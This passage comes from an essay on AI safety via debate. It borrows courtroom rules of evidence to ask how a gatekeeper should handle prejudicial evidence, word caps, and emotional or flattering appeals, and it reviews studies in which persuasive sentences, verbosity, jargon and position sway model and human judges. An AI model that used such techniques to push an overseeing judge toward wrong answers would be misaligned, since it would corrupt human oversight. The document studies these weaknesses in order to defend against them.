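| Never hears of it | 33% | −1.01 |
| Treats the ratio as 6 | 75% | −1.32 |

Excluding the conviction leaves the judge at 33% when the correct figure is 43%, so admitting it can help even a judge who slightly exaggerates its weight. A judge who treats the ratio as 2 exaggerates but still does slightly better with the conviction than without it, while one who treats the ratio as 6 does much better without it.

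If R is greater than 1 and the judge overrates the item, exclusion wins roughly when

log(R′/R) > log(R), or equivalently R′ > R²

The left side of the first inequality measures how much the judge exaggerates the item, and the right side measures what the item is worth, so exclusion is better when prejudice outweighs probative value on a logarithmic scale. The approximation is most accurate for weak items. For the conviction, it gives a cutoff of 1.5² = 2.25, compared with an exact figure of about 2.23. Admission always helps if the judge underrates an item but still moves in the right direction, and it never helps if the item is worthless or moves the judge in the wrong direction.

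Lempert reached a similar conclusion without this formula. He argued that treating a ratio of 2 as 20 might well change the outcome of a trial, but treating 100 as 1,000 probably would not. If the odds start out even, excluding the evidence scores −1.00 in both cases. Admitting it scores −1.51 in the first case and −0.10 in the second, even though the judge exaggerates the ratio tenfold each time. This fits the courts' reluctance to exclude strong evidence just because jurors may think it even stronger.

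A gatekeeper that knew both ratios would do best with a plain "outweighs" test. Adding "substantially" makes sense if the gatekeeper rules before the opponent has replied. If the opponent can point out that the conviction is 20 years old, the judge may treat the ratio as 2 instead of 6.

The conviction's effect also depends on how the judge is scored. Suppose only the final verdict counts. A judge who never hears of the conviction blames the niece and is right 57% of the time. A judge who weighs it correctly reaches the same verdict, so the conviction doesn't help in this case. A judge who gives it too much weight, and puts the probability of the gardener's guilt at 75%, blames the gardener and is right only 43% of the time.

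### Prejudice that leaves the probability unchanged

A judge can estimate the probability correctly and still give a prejudiced verdict. Lempert prefers to reserve the word "prejudice" for this problem, which he explains in terms of how much a juror would regret each kind of mistake. A juror who thinks convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 91%. If the defendant seems evil, the same juror may think a wrongful conviction is only five times as bad, and the threshold falls to 83%.

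Something similar could happen in the letter debate. Suppose the judge correctly puts the probability that the gardener is guilty at 43%, but because of his record feels that wrongly blaming the niece would be twice as bad as wrongly blaming him. To minimise regret, the judge should then blame the gardener whenever that probability is above 33%, so the judge names him even though the niece is more likely to be guilty.

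A decision to admit or exclude the conviction based only on R and R′ would miss this. Asking the judge for a probability as well as a verdict would help detect it, because a program could then flag any verdict that goes against the answer the judge considers more likely.

### What the gatekeeper would have to know

The main objection to a balancing test is that the gatekeeper must know an item's probative value, which depends on the rest of the story. Suppose the debate is about whether a gardener stole a letter, and one debater cites his old conviction for theft. The conviction is weak evidence against him if someone framed him for the old theft, and stronger evidence if that theft was also of a letter. The debate is meant to bring out facts like these, so a gatekeeper that already knew them might not need the debate.

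Lempert accepts that a court often cannot say what the ratio is. He thinks it should treat the item as relevant if a reasonable jury could find the ratio more than slightly different from 1. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has proposed an amendment to Rule 104 with a similarly low standard for relevance. But a gatekeeper that balances value against prejudice needs some idea of how large the ratio is, and deferring to the jury doesn't provide one.

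The gatekeeper does not need to know the true ratio exactly, though. If the judge starts at odds of 1:2 and will treat the ratio as 6, exclusion gives the better score whenever the true ratio is between 1 and about 2.4. But misjudging which side of 2.4 the true ratio falls on can make the score much worse. If the true ratio is 4, exclusion scores −1.25 and admission −0.94. Excluding the conviction then lowers the score by about 0.31 bits, as much as exclusion raised it when the true ratio was 1.5.

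### Deciding by category

With a fixed rule, the gatekeeper doesn't have to assess each item. Someone decides once whether old convictions, for example, help or harm the judge on average, and the gatekeeper then only has to recognise an old conviction.

Suppose half of all old convictions have a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and half have a ratio of 4, while the judge starts at odds of 1:2 and treats every ratio as 6. Always excluding and always admitting both score about −1.13 on average. A gatekeeper that could tell the two kinds apart, excluding the weaker convictions and admitting the stronger ones, would score −0.98. The fixed rule is still worth using if gatekeepers are bad at telling them apart, which is plausible given how courts have handled Rule 609.

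A category can also rest on poor reasoning. Northeastern Law Magazine's *In My Opinion* criticises the "dubious logic" of courts that treat every serious crime as a sign of dishonesty, on the theory that anyone who breaks the law has lied to society. At common law, a felon could not testify.

Categories of evidence taken from trials may suit fiction especially badly. Detective writers like to give an innocent character a criminal past to mislead the reader. If they do this often enough, a character's old conviction is evidence that someone else committed the crime (a likelihood ratio below 1), which statistics on real burglaries would not show.

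### Calibrating on known answers

Developers could estimate both ratios from stories whose culprits they know. They would get R′ by running the judge with and without the conviction, and R by counting how often guilty and innocent suspects have a conviction.

Estimating R takes a lot of data. Suppose 30 of 200 guilty suspects and 20 of 200 innocent ones have a conviction. The estimated ratio is 1.5, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 2.5. The developers could not be sure that exclusion was right, because the interval extends above the 2.4 cutoff as well as below 1. A narrower category, such as convictions for stealing letters, would have even fewer cases.

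The same data could instead help correct the judge. Khan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo as a judge on 569 examples from the human debates that Michael and colleagues collected. Its accuracy improved when it learned to give only the correct answer, but fell when it learned to imitate the human judges' reasoning. Putting four worked examples in GPT-4-Turbo's prompt raised its accuracy by up to 6 percentage points. These tests measured overall accuracy, so they don't show whether the judges got better at weighing any particular kind of evidence.

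Lempert also prefers to give jurors the information they need to weigh an item properly. A gatekeeper could admit the gardener's conviction with a note that 15% of guilty suspects and 10% of innocent ones have a similar record. If the note brings the judge's ratio below about 2.2, the gatekeeper no longer has a reason to exclude the conviction.

Both approaches assume that the questions with known answers resemble the ones debate is meant to settle. This is hard to check, since debate is most useful for questions that nobody can answer any other way. Developers would also have to repeat the measurements during training, in case debaters learn to mention only the convictions that sound worst.

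### Caps that ignore content

A gatekeeper can enforce a word limit without the knowledge needed to weigh evidence, because it only has to count words. The limit isn't strictly an admissibility rule, but it serves much of the same purpose as the part of Rule 403 that lets courts exclude evidence to avoid delay and wasted time.

Khan and colleagues limited the length of arguments because they had found that model judges favoured longer ones. They noticed this while trying to improve debaters by having another model criticise their drafts. The revised arguments won more often, but they were also longer, so it was unclear whether they were any better.

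Khan and colleagues tested the effect of argument length by telling debaters based on Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo to write arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words. The six debaters played a tournament on 291 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Each debater's rating depended on how often it won, and longer arguments earned higher ratings. Khan and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards length, though they acknowledge that length is hard to separate from quality. A 300-word argument has room for more evidence, so some of the advantage may have been deserved.

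In their main experiments, they rejected any argument shorter than 70 words or longer than 150. They generated three candidates for each argument they needed. When too few fell within the limits, they used rejected candidates, truncating them if necessary. Each debate could contain at most 900 words.

They also showed judges the same arguments twice, swapping the answers' A and B labels, to test whether an answer's position affected the verdict. It sometimes did, most often with GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weakest judge. GPT-4-Turbo was sometimes more than 98% confident in a decision that it reversed when the labels were swapped. Human judges showed little of this bias when they had a debate to read.

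The gatekeeper knows the true ratio only for position. If the experimenter assigns the labels at random, whether an answer is labeled A is unrelated to whether it is correct, so R is exactly 1 and any effect on the judge is prejudice. The gatekeeper can't exclude position, because each answer has to appear somewhere. Khan and colleagues instead ran every judgment in both orders, so that neither answer gained an advantage overall. A developer could settle a single debate by averaging the probabilities the judge gives an answer in the two orders.

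These judges are now old, and stronger models may be less sensitive to position. The preference for length, however, persisted in the newer judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiments.

Limiting the number of rounds may do little harm to judges' accuracy. When Khan and colleagues extended debates to as many as six rounds, model judges were most accurate after one or two. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy dropped significantly after the second round, while GPT-4-Turbo's stayed high. Khan and colleagues still used three rounds in their main experiments so that debaters could criticise each other in the second and defend themselves in the third.

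### When a neutral cap hurts the honest side

A word cap applies equally to both debaters, but the truth may take longer to explain. Suppose the debater who blames the gardener is wrong and can make an insinuation about him in 15 words, while the opponent needs 45 words to answer each one. With 150 words apiece, the first debater makes ten insinuations and the opponent answers three, leaving seven unanswered. Raising the cap to 300 words leaves 14 unanswered. A tighter cap helps the honest side in this case, unless the judge learns to distrust a debater after seeing a few insinuations fail.

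A tighter word cap does harm if the honest side has to present one long argument. Suppose one debater blames the gardener by simply saying he was near the desk, and the honest debater needs 400 words to show, hour by hour, that he never was. Three rounds of 150 words leave enough room for that, but three rounds of 100 do not.

A minimum length can also exclude decisive evidence. The statement "The gardener was in hospital that week" could settle the debate, but a filter with a 70-word minimum would reject it. The honest debater would have to pad it with weaker points, which gives the opponent more to attack.

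Khan and colleagues reported the length tournament's ratings for correct and incorrect answers combined, so the ratings don't show which side a cap favours. Developers could find out by varying the cap on questions with known answers and recording how often the correct side wins. If that side loses because it runs out of words, developers could give debaters extra words for replies. But debaters would then have a reason to present new accusations as replies, and the gatekeeper would have to read the arguments to tell the difference.

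## Bans on emotional, flattering and stylistic appeals

Unlike a word limit, a ban on emotional or flattering appeals requires the gatekeeper to read each remark and decide whether it is evidence or only pressure on the judge, which can depend on the question being debated.

### What the bans would cover

A debater who appeals to pity or fear tries to make the judge favour an answer because of how its consequences feel. "If you blame the gardener, his children will go hungry" is an appeal to pity, since their hunger makes it no less likely that he took the letter. But a description of harm is evidence when the question is about harm. If the debate were about how much the household owed a gardener it had wrongly dismissed, his children's hunger would be relevant. Emotions inside the story can also be evidence. If the niece was weeping before anyone had noticed that the letter was gone, she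 may already have known.

Flattery praises the judge to win agreement, as in "a reader as sharp as you will see through the gardener's alibi". It has almost no legitimate use. When a judge asks about the key, for example, the debater's answer is just as informative without a compliment on the question.

A personal attack, such as "the cook is a spiteful gossip", invites the judge to dislike someone. An attack on the cook's credibility, such as "the cook told the inspector she was at market and told the niece she was in the kitchen", is relevant if the case depends on her word. Rule 608 of the Federal Rules of Evidence draws a similar line by letting parties attack a witness's character for truthfulness, but not the witness's character in general. When debaters attack each other, "my opponent is desperate" is useless to the judge, but "my opponent cut that quotation short" is a reason to check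 the opponent's next quotation.

Borrowed authority makes a claim sound expert without supplying an expert's evidence. A debater might write that "any forensic examiner would confirm" a match between the bootprints and the gardener's boots when no examiner appears in the story. Jargon can have the same effect, as when the debater calls the match a "footwear-impression concordance". But some technical terms convey relevant information. If the debater suspects that a letter found later is a forgery, it may matter that the writer used iron gall ink, which darkens after writing.

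A rough test is to restate the remark in neutral terms and ask whether it would still change the probability of the disputed fact. The remark about the cook's two stories passes this test, but the one about the hungry children doesn't. Debaters with weak cases may be more likely to beg for pity, though. If so, a gatekeeper that deletes the appeal also removes a clue that the debater is wrong.

### Limits on closing argument

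American courts restrict many of these appeals in closing argument. Lawyers may argue forcefully and draw inferences from the evidence, but they may not rely on facts outside it or appeal to jurors' prejudices. Rule 3.4 of the American Bar Association's model rules of conduct also forbids lawyers to state a personal opinion about a witness's credibility or a defendant's guilt, since jurors might defer to the lawyer's standing. An AI debater with an assigned answer should be even less free to write "I am convinced that the niece did it", because it would have defended the other answer if assigned it.

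The "golden rule" ban forbids lawyers to ask jurors to put themselves in a party's place. In an injury case, a lawyer may describe the plaintiff's life without a leg but may not ask jurors how much money they would want for losing a leg. The usual reason is that jurors who imagine themselves as a party stop judging neutrally. Some courts apply the ban only to arguments about damages. In *Caudle v. District of Columbia* (2013), a lawyer for police officers claiming retaliation asked jurors to imagine being in the officers' position. A federal appeals court applied the ban to liability too and ordered a new trial, partly because of that request.

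In the letter debate, a debater who said "imagine finding your own mother's last letter gone" would break this rule. A debater who asked "Would a guilty niece have raised the alarm herself?" would also be asking the judge to imagine someone else's situation, but to predict how she would behave, which bears on who took the letter. A ban on every invitation to imagine would exclude both.

Courts usually enforce these limits after the jury has heard the remark. The trial judge can tell the jury to disregard it, and a higher court can order a new trial, but many improper remarks lead to neither. In *Darden v. Wainwright* (1986), a prosecutor had called the defendant an animal in his closing argument. The Supreme Court agreed that the argument was improper but let the conviction stand. In a written debate, the gatekeeper can instead remove an improper remark before the judge reads it.

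### Manipulated style in detective debates

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether style can change human verdicts. They used four short detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each described the scene, argued its case and gave a rebuttal. The instructions barred the debaters from inventing facts or using outside evidence.

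The experimenters then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal using one of four manipulations:

- Anchoring arranges the argument so that an early piece of information dominates the judge's impression.
- Verbosity makes the speeches longer and adds a supporting reason.
- The fallacy manipulation uses flawed reasoning, such as a false choice between two options or a distorted version of the opponent's view.
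- Jargon adds technical or legal-sounding language without adding substance.

Each of the four stories had one plain debate, plus two versions of each of the four manipulations on each side, for a total of 68 debates. The analysis covered 369 participants, who each judged one debate and earned a small bonus for naming the true culprit.

To measure the effect, Liu and colleagues compared how often a side won when it was the manipulated one and when its opponent was:

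Δ = ½ [P(A wins | A manipulated) − P(A wins | B manipulated)]

They estimated these probabilities with a logistic regression, which gave a Δ of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). A side that would win half its debates with plain speeches would therefore win about 59% of them with manipulated ones.

| Manipulation | Shift towards the manipulated side (points) | 95% interval |
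|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |

No single manipulation had a statistically significant effect, and the results do not show that one works better than another. The pooled result is fairly strong, but this experiment gives little support for banning jargon alone.

Before using the manipulated debates, Liu and colleagues tested them on six AI models acting as judges. They kept a debate only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away, and regenerated the rest. This selection probably makes the effect larger than it would be for an ordinary debater who uses jargon. That matters less if the concern is training, because training also selects for whatever moves the judge.

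A more serious limitation for debate is that the opponent's speeches stayed the same as in the plain version. The opponent was answering an argument that the participants never saw, so it could not point out the fallacy or translate the jargon. The experiment shows that style can move people who have read both sides, but it did not test whether style still moves them after an opponent has exposed it.

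Of the participants who read a manipulated debate, 88 (about 30%) correctly identified the manipulated side, and only 11% identified the type of manipulation. Those 88 chose the manipulated side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other participants. Noticing the manipulation may have protected them. But they answered the question about bias after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

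Speaking order appeared to have an even larger effect. Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the true culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, the order was fixed within each story, with the true accusation first in two stories and second in the other two. With only four stories, part of the difference may reflect which mysteries were easier.

Liu and colleagues' results give some reason to worry about presentation, but they cannot justify a ban on emotional appeals because the study did not test appeals to pity or fear, flattery of the judge or abuse of a suspect.

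### Flattery and pity on model judges

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (*Can You Trick the Grader?*, 2025) tested some of these appeals on 14 AI judges. They took questions from six mathematics benchmarks and had GPT-4o write solutions containing deliberate mistakes. The judges scored each solution from 0 to 5, first as written and then with a persuasive sentence added. Because the mathematics stayed the same, any change in the score came from the added sentence.

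Of the seven kinds of sentence, one flattered the judge's expertise and another sought pity for a writer working under difficult circumstances. The other five appealed to authority (a mathematics expert had checked the solution), majority (most people agreed with it), consistency (the judge had approved similar reasoning before), identity (the judge, as a model built to value logic, would naturally agree) and reciprocity (the judge should reward the writer's effort).

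The table covers four of the judges on all six benchmarks, or 24 cases per technique. The averages include cases in which the score fell, whereas Hwang and colleagues average only the increases.

| Technique | Cases in which the score rose | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 22 | +3.2% |
| Reciprocity | 23 | +2.2% |
| Identity | 20 | +1.8% |
| Authority | 18 | +1.5% |
| Flattery | 16 | +0.4% |
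| Majority | 11 | −0.7% |
| Pity | 7 | −1.0% |

Flattery and pity were among the weakest techniques. Pity usually lowered the score, perhaps because it suggested that the solution might be flawed. GPT-4o, the most capable of the four models, gave lower scores to solutions that included flattery on five of the six benchmarks.

The stronger techniques are harder to write a rule against. "This is the kind of reasoning you have consistently supported" is neither emotional nor obviously a compliment. In the letter debate, a debater might say "you have always insisted on physical evidence, and the boots are physical evidence", which mixes a genuine point with an invented claim about the judge's past decisions. A rule against unverifiable claims about the judge would cover this better than a rule against flattery.

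Combining techniques increased the effect. With one mid-sized judge, Qwen 2.5 14B, consistency and identity appeals together raised scores by 5.8% to 10.6%, depending on the benchmark. The same judge also compared pairs of solutions, which is closer to a debate. Adding a consistency appeal to one solution raised its win rate from 36% to 42%, while the other solution's win rate fell only from 41% to 40.5%. Most of the gain came from comparisons that the judge had previously called ties.

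However, neither solution's writer could reply to the other, and the models are now old. Every solution in the scoring test was also wrong, so the experiment shows that persuasive sentences can raise the scores of bad answers, but it doesn't show whether they make a judge worse at telling bad answers from good ones. If both sides flatter the judge equally and their scores rise together, the verdict may not change.

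### Good advocacy and hard cases

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) had two advocates argue opposite sides before a judge, as in a debate. The cases were 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the courts' own judges had disagreed. Four AI models of differing ability wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 model set-ups acted as judges. The advocates were assigned sides at random, so each would have won about half the time before a judge that ignored the quality of the advocacy.

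Suttle and Lillis define how persuadable a judge is, for a given pair of advocates, as

p₂ = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

where m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of cases each advocate won and n is the number of trials. The measure runs from 0, when the advocates win equally often, to 0.5, when one always wins. All 20 judges responded to the quality of the advocate. Averaged over all pairs, the more successful advocate won between 58% and 70% of the time, depending on the judge. In the most lopsided pairing, the range was from 63% to just over 90%.

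This could simply mean that better advocates make better legal points. To test this, Suttle and Lillis gave the advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case. If the weaker advocates were losing because they missed good points, the summary should have helped them catch up. The gap narrowed for 14 of the 20 judges, but never by a statistically significant amount. In another test, a model with the summary argued against the same model without it. The model with the summary won more often in all eight combinations of advocate and judge, though usually by a small margin (win rates ranged from 51% to 68%). Legal content therefore has some effect, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the stronger advocates' remaining advantage comes from rhetoric.

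People also had trouble telling good arguments from bad ones. Two law graduates compared pairs of arguments for the same side and agreed on which was more persuasive in only 100 of 180 pairs. If experts disagree this often, a gatekeeper that tries to remove unearned persuasiveness will have no clear standard.

The experiments did not test flattery or emotional appeals separately, but one result concerns a related weakness, AI models' tendency to agree with their users. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a large reasoning budget, changed its verdict in 11% of trials when it read the case afresh with only an argument for the other side. It changed its verdict in 55% of trials when a user made the same argument in reply to its earlier verdict. Suttle and Lillis think that hearing two opposing parties largely removes this problem, because the judge has no single user to please. A debate can preserve this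 advantage by giving the judge a fresh transcript instead of letting one debater talk with it.

### Do facts persuade more than feelings?

A ban on emotional appeals would achieve little if debaters mostly persuade people in other ways. In three experiments reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), AI models tried to change the minds of 76,977 people in Britain about political issues. The experimenters told the models to use one of eight randomly assigned strategies, including storytelling, appeals to the listener's moral values, and facts and evidence.

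The instruction to use facts moved opinions the most, by 10.60 percentage points, compared with 8.34 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to moral values and "deep canvassing", a sympathetic style of conversation that draws out the listener's own experiences, both did worse than the plain instruction. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

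Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including champion debaters, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the experimenters limited it to human length and speed, that number fell to about 12 and its advantage over coached debaters disappeared. Some of the human persuaders reported relying more on stories, the listener's values or sympathetic questions than on facts, and their conversations were no more persuasive than those that relied mainly on facts.

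False claims went with about as much persuasion as true ones, and listeners' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false (r = 0.05). These are correlations, since nobody randomly assigned the number of claims. But together with the randomised test of strategies, they suggest that a debater trained to win would learn to make many factual claims sooner than it would learn to appeal to pity. In the 2025 experiments, selecting the replies that another model predicted would be most persuasive did increase the number of claims made by openly available models.

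Emotional appeals may matter more for getting people to act than for changing their attitudes. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask people to sign real petitions. Factual information about the issue was the most effective strategy for changing attitudes but the least effective for getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, while a mixture of all the strategies, including emotional appeals, raised it by 23.7. Every strategy increased signing, and the differences between strategies were small.

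Giving a verdict on who took a letter is more like stating an attitude than signing a petition, because the judge only has to report which answer seems right. For such verdicts, the evidence gives more reason to worry about dense factual claims than about emotion. The comparison with debate is loose, though, because the listeners had no opponent to tell them which claims were false, and most political questions have no official answer. Verified quotations also restrict invented facts, which nothing in these conversations did, but a debater can still overwhelm the judge with true but minor facts.

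### Prohibition, paraphrase and checklists

Suppose the debater who blames the gardener writes: "A judge of your experience won't be fooled. This wretched man, whose boots were thick with clay, has robbed this grieving family." The passage contains flattery, abuse, an appeal to pity and one piece of evidence, the clay on the gardener's boots.

Under a prohibition, the gatekeeper could return the passage to be rewritten. The debater would keep the evidence about the boots and drop the rest, so the judge would lose nothing useful. If the gatekeeper simply deleted the second sentence, it would remove the evidence along with the abuse. A penalty during training avoids deletion, but it also pushes debaters towards whatever the rule still allows. Judging by Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, they would probably make more factual claims.

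In neutral paraphrase, a third AI model rewrites both debaters' speeches in plain language, and the judge reads only the rewritten versions. The model might turn the passage into "The debater says that the gardener took the letter and cites his boots, which were 'thick with clay'." The gatekeeper then never has to decide whether a remark broke a rule. The model would have to leave verified quotations unchanged.

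Having a model paraphrase each argument should work well against jargon and compliments, and it would make the two sides sound alike. It would do less about fallacies, because a faithful paraphrase would preserve a false choice, and a model that repaired the reasoning would be helping the debater. A paraphrase could also weaken a good argument by turning "the gardener could not have reached the study before three" into "the gardener was probably elsewhere", so the debater should be able to check the paraphrase and object to it. Paraphrasing also wouldn't reduce the number of claims a debater makes.

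Neither Liu and colleagues nor Hwang and colleagues tested paraphrase. A good test would be to have one model paraphrase all the arguments that Suttle and Lillis collected, then have the judges decide the cases again. If the stronger advocates lost their advantage, it probably came from style, provided the paraphrases kept every legal point. A second test, on questions with known answers, would show whether paraphrase also makes judges more accurate.

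A checklist changes how the judge evaluates the speeches without restricting what debaters can say. Liu and colleagues suggest asking judges to assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before they decide. They cite earlier work on courtroom judges in support, and report that checklists and similar procedures have made different judges' decisions more alike. This does not necessarily make the decisions more accurate, since judges can agree on a wrong answer.

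Their own study provides weak evidence that directing attention to physical evidence could help. Participants who explained their verdict in terms of physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. But people who were already good at solving the mysteries may have been more likely to focus on physical evidence, in which case telling everyone to do so might not help.

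Hwang and colleagues told one model judge to ignore any attempt to persuade it, which reduced the effect of some techniques, including appeals to consistency, but not others. Asking the judge to reason step by step tended to make the problem worse, because its reasoning picked up the persuasive language. A fixed checklist might avoid this if each item required something specific, such as listing every claim beside the quotation that supports it. Flattery such as "a judge of your experience" would have no place on that list. The judge could also more easily notice when an argument consisted of many weak claims, though filling in the list would take more effort.

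Flattery is the easiest appeal to prohibit, because an honest debater never needs it. The case for prohibiting appeals to pity and fear is much weaker. Model judges showed little sign of being moved by pity, and the ban would do the most damage in debates about harm. If two debaters disagree about whether a medicine is safe, the honest one may have to describe frightening side effects, and this evidence would be lost if a gatekeeper removed everything frightening.

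## Who applies the rules and how reliably

Whoever applies a rule against appeals to pity has to distinguish them from relevant arguments. Suppose the debater who blames the gardener writes, "The niece is nineteen and an orphan. If you name her, her aunt will turn her out of the house." The rule forbids this, because what happens to the niece afterwards has no bearing on who took the letter. But the rule should allow the debater to write, "The niece depends on her aunt for every penny, so she had little reason to risk stealing from her," because this is an argument about motive.

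### Five ways to stop one plea

| Gatekeeper | What the judge sees | What it costs | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical check | The speech without any sentence that contains a listed word | Someone writes the list once | Misses pleas in other words and removes innocent uses of listed ones |
| Screening model | A speech that the debater has rewritten | An extra model run per speech, plus the rewriting | Mistakes the purpose of a remark |
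| Opponent's objection | The speech without whatever the opponent successfully challenged | The opponent's effort, plus a ruling on each objection | Lets through whatever the opponent overlooks |
| Instruction to disregard | The plea and an order to ignore it | Almost nothing | The plea still moves the judge |
| Penalty in training | A speech by a debater that has learned not to plead | Many training debates with the pleas labelled | The debater also drops legitimate arguments that resemble pleas |

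A mechanical check for appeals to pity might delete every sentence containing "orphan", "pity" or "mercy". It would miss "she has nobody else in the world", and it would delete "the letter names the orphan who will inherit the house", which could be the motive in a debate about a theft. The check always treats the same words the same way, so it suits verifying quotations and counting words, but it can't reliably detect appeals to pity because they have no fixed vocabulary.

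An opponent who objects has read the story, so it may be able to point out that the aunt has already forgiven the niece, which a screening model without the text could not do. Someone still has to rule on each objection, but only the remarks that the opponent challenges need a ruling. The opponent also gains by objecting to good arguments, so a failed objection should carry a penalty, such as losing some words from the next speech.

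A training penalty has to be large enough to deter pleas but small enough to spare arguments that look like them. Suppose a win is worth 1, a plea raises the debater's chance of winning by 0.04, and a motive argument raises it by 0.03. A detector flags 70% of pleas and 10% of motive arguments, and each flag subtracts λ from the debater's reward. Making a plea then lowers the debater's expected reward when 0.7λ > 0.04, or λ is above about 0.06, and making a motive argument lowers it when 0.1λ > 0.03, or λ is above 0.3. A penalty between these values deters the plea but not the motive argument, while a larger one deters both. People reading the transcripts wouldn't notice the loss, because the debater never writes the missing argument.

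### Telling people to disregard what they know

When jurors hear inadmissible material, the judge usually instructs them to disregard it. Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006), in *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, combined 175 statistical tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence shifted verdicts in the direction it supported, and instructions to ignore it did not eliminate the effect. Temple Law School's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain* quotes their description of the remaining effect as small but "quite robust".

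When the evidence favoured the prosecution, instructions to disregard it worked less well if the courtroom judge gave no reason or said the evidence had been obtained illegally. An instruction about the niece should therefore probably explain that her hardship is not evidence of who took the letter. Temple Law School lists several reasons why instructions fail. Jurors may resist being told what not to consider, or may not understand the legal language. They may also have already built the evidence into their story of what happened, which an instruction does not change.

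Steblay and colleagues also found that evidence gained force when lawyers contested it and the court then admitted it. Similarly, if the judge in a debate sees the opponent object to the motive argument and fail, the argument may seem more important. A written debate can avoid this by sending objections to the gatekeeper privately.

Some inadmissible evidence is harder to ignore than the rest. In two experiments, *Jurors' Responses to Unusual Inadmissible Evidence* (Pickel, Karam and Warner, 2009) found that mock jurors ignored neutral inadmissible evidence but not unusual items. In *Inadmissible evidence and juror verdicts*, 288 mock jurors watched a videotaped trial. Inadmissible evidence for acquittal made them less likely to convict, while inadmissible evidence for conviction made no significant difference. Whether the instructions stressed the defendant's rights or an accurate verdict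 also made no difference. These results suggest that the plea for the niece would be hard to set aside, because it is vivid and argues for clearing her. But neither paper tested a plea for pity, and the meta-analysis found lasting effects from evidence on both sides.

Jurors can also try so hard to ignore prejudicial evidence that they slant their thinking towards the defendant, according to the research summary *Can Jurors Ignore Inadmissible Evidence*. In the letter debate, a judge who overcorrected for the plea would become too ready to blame the niece, and the debater who broke the rule would be worse off than if the gatekeeper had deleted the plea.

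More elaborate instructions may work better. Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara (2024), in *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, tested four additions to the standard instruction: making jurors suspicious of the evidence, giving them a substantive reason to disregard it, having them commit to doing so, and having them advise future jurors. Their first experiment compared all 16 combinations, and the four worked best together. Their second used a hypothetical murder trial in which some jurors never heard the inadmissible evidence, some heard it without objection, some heard it and received the standard instruction, and some heard it and received the instruction with all four additions. Convictions were significantly lower with all four additions. Fewer convictions are an improvement only down to the rate among jurors who never heard the evidence, because below that rate jurors are overcorrecting.

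### Judges who ruled the evidence out themselves

Courts often assume that professional judges, unlike jurors, can ignore inadmissible information, and they apply the rules of evidence less strictly when a judge decides a case alone. *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005) tested this assumption with questionnaires at five conferences for American judges. In each scenario, one group read a case and another group read the same case with inadmissible information added, so a difference in their decisions showed the influence of that information.

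Five of the seven kinds of information influenced the judges:

- a demand that one side had made in settlement talks;
- a conversation protected by attorney–client privilege;
- the sexual history of an alleged rape victim;
- a plaintiff's criminal convictions;
- information that the government had promised not to use at sentencing.

The judges did manage to ignore a confession that the police had obtained in violation of the right to counsel. They also ignored the outcome of a search when deciding whether there had been probable cause for it. *Smart people (like smart lawyers) can come up with very good explanations* (2011), a blog post about the study, reports that 17.7% of judges who had not heard a suppressed statement voted to convict, compared with 20.7% of those who had, a difference that was not statistically significant.

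An early version of the sexual-history scenario shows how such a test can fail. Only 4 of 33 judges convicted without the inadmissible information, and 1 of 33 convicted with it. The information was supposed to encourage acquittal, but too few judges convicted without it for the scenario to show much effect. Wistrich and colleagues strengthened the prosecution's evidence and ran the scenario again with other judges. A test of whether a debate's judge can ignore a plea likewise needs debates close enough for the plea to change the verdict.

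The information still influenced the judges even when they had ruled it inadmissible themselves. This is strong evidence against having the same person screen a debate and decide it, because a judge who recognises that the niece's hardship is irrelevant can still be swayed by it.

### Models told to ignore something

Khan and colleagues saw a similar failure in their model judges, which sometimes accepted quotations marked as unverified, despite being told to trust only verified ones. They treated this as a form of sycophancy, a tendency to agree with what someone says, and revised the judge's prompt to reduce it. The models date from 2023, so current ones may follow such an instruction better. In grading experiments by Hwang and colleagues, telling a model to ignore persuasion reduced the effect of some persuasive techniques but not others.

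Developers could measure this for their own judge with the comparison Sandberg and colleagues used for jurors. Suppose the judge clears the niece in 50% of debates without the plea, 58% with it, and 55% with the plea and an instruction to ignore it. The plea adds 8 points and the instruction removes 3 of them, so more than half of the effect remains.

With an AI judge, though, the instruction is mostly unnecessary, because a developer can delete the plea and show the edited transcript to a fresh copy of the judge that has never read the plea. A court would need a new jury to do the same. The developer must also delete any reply to the plea, since "my opponent wants you to feel sorry for the niece" would reveal roughly what the plea said. An instruction still makes sense when a person is judging a live debate and nobody can replace them.

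### How well models recognise a breach

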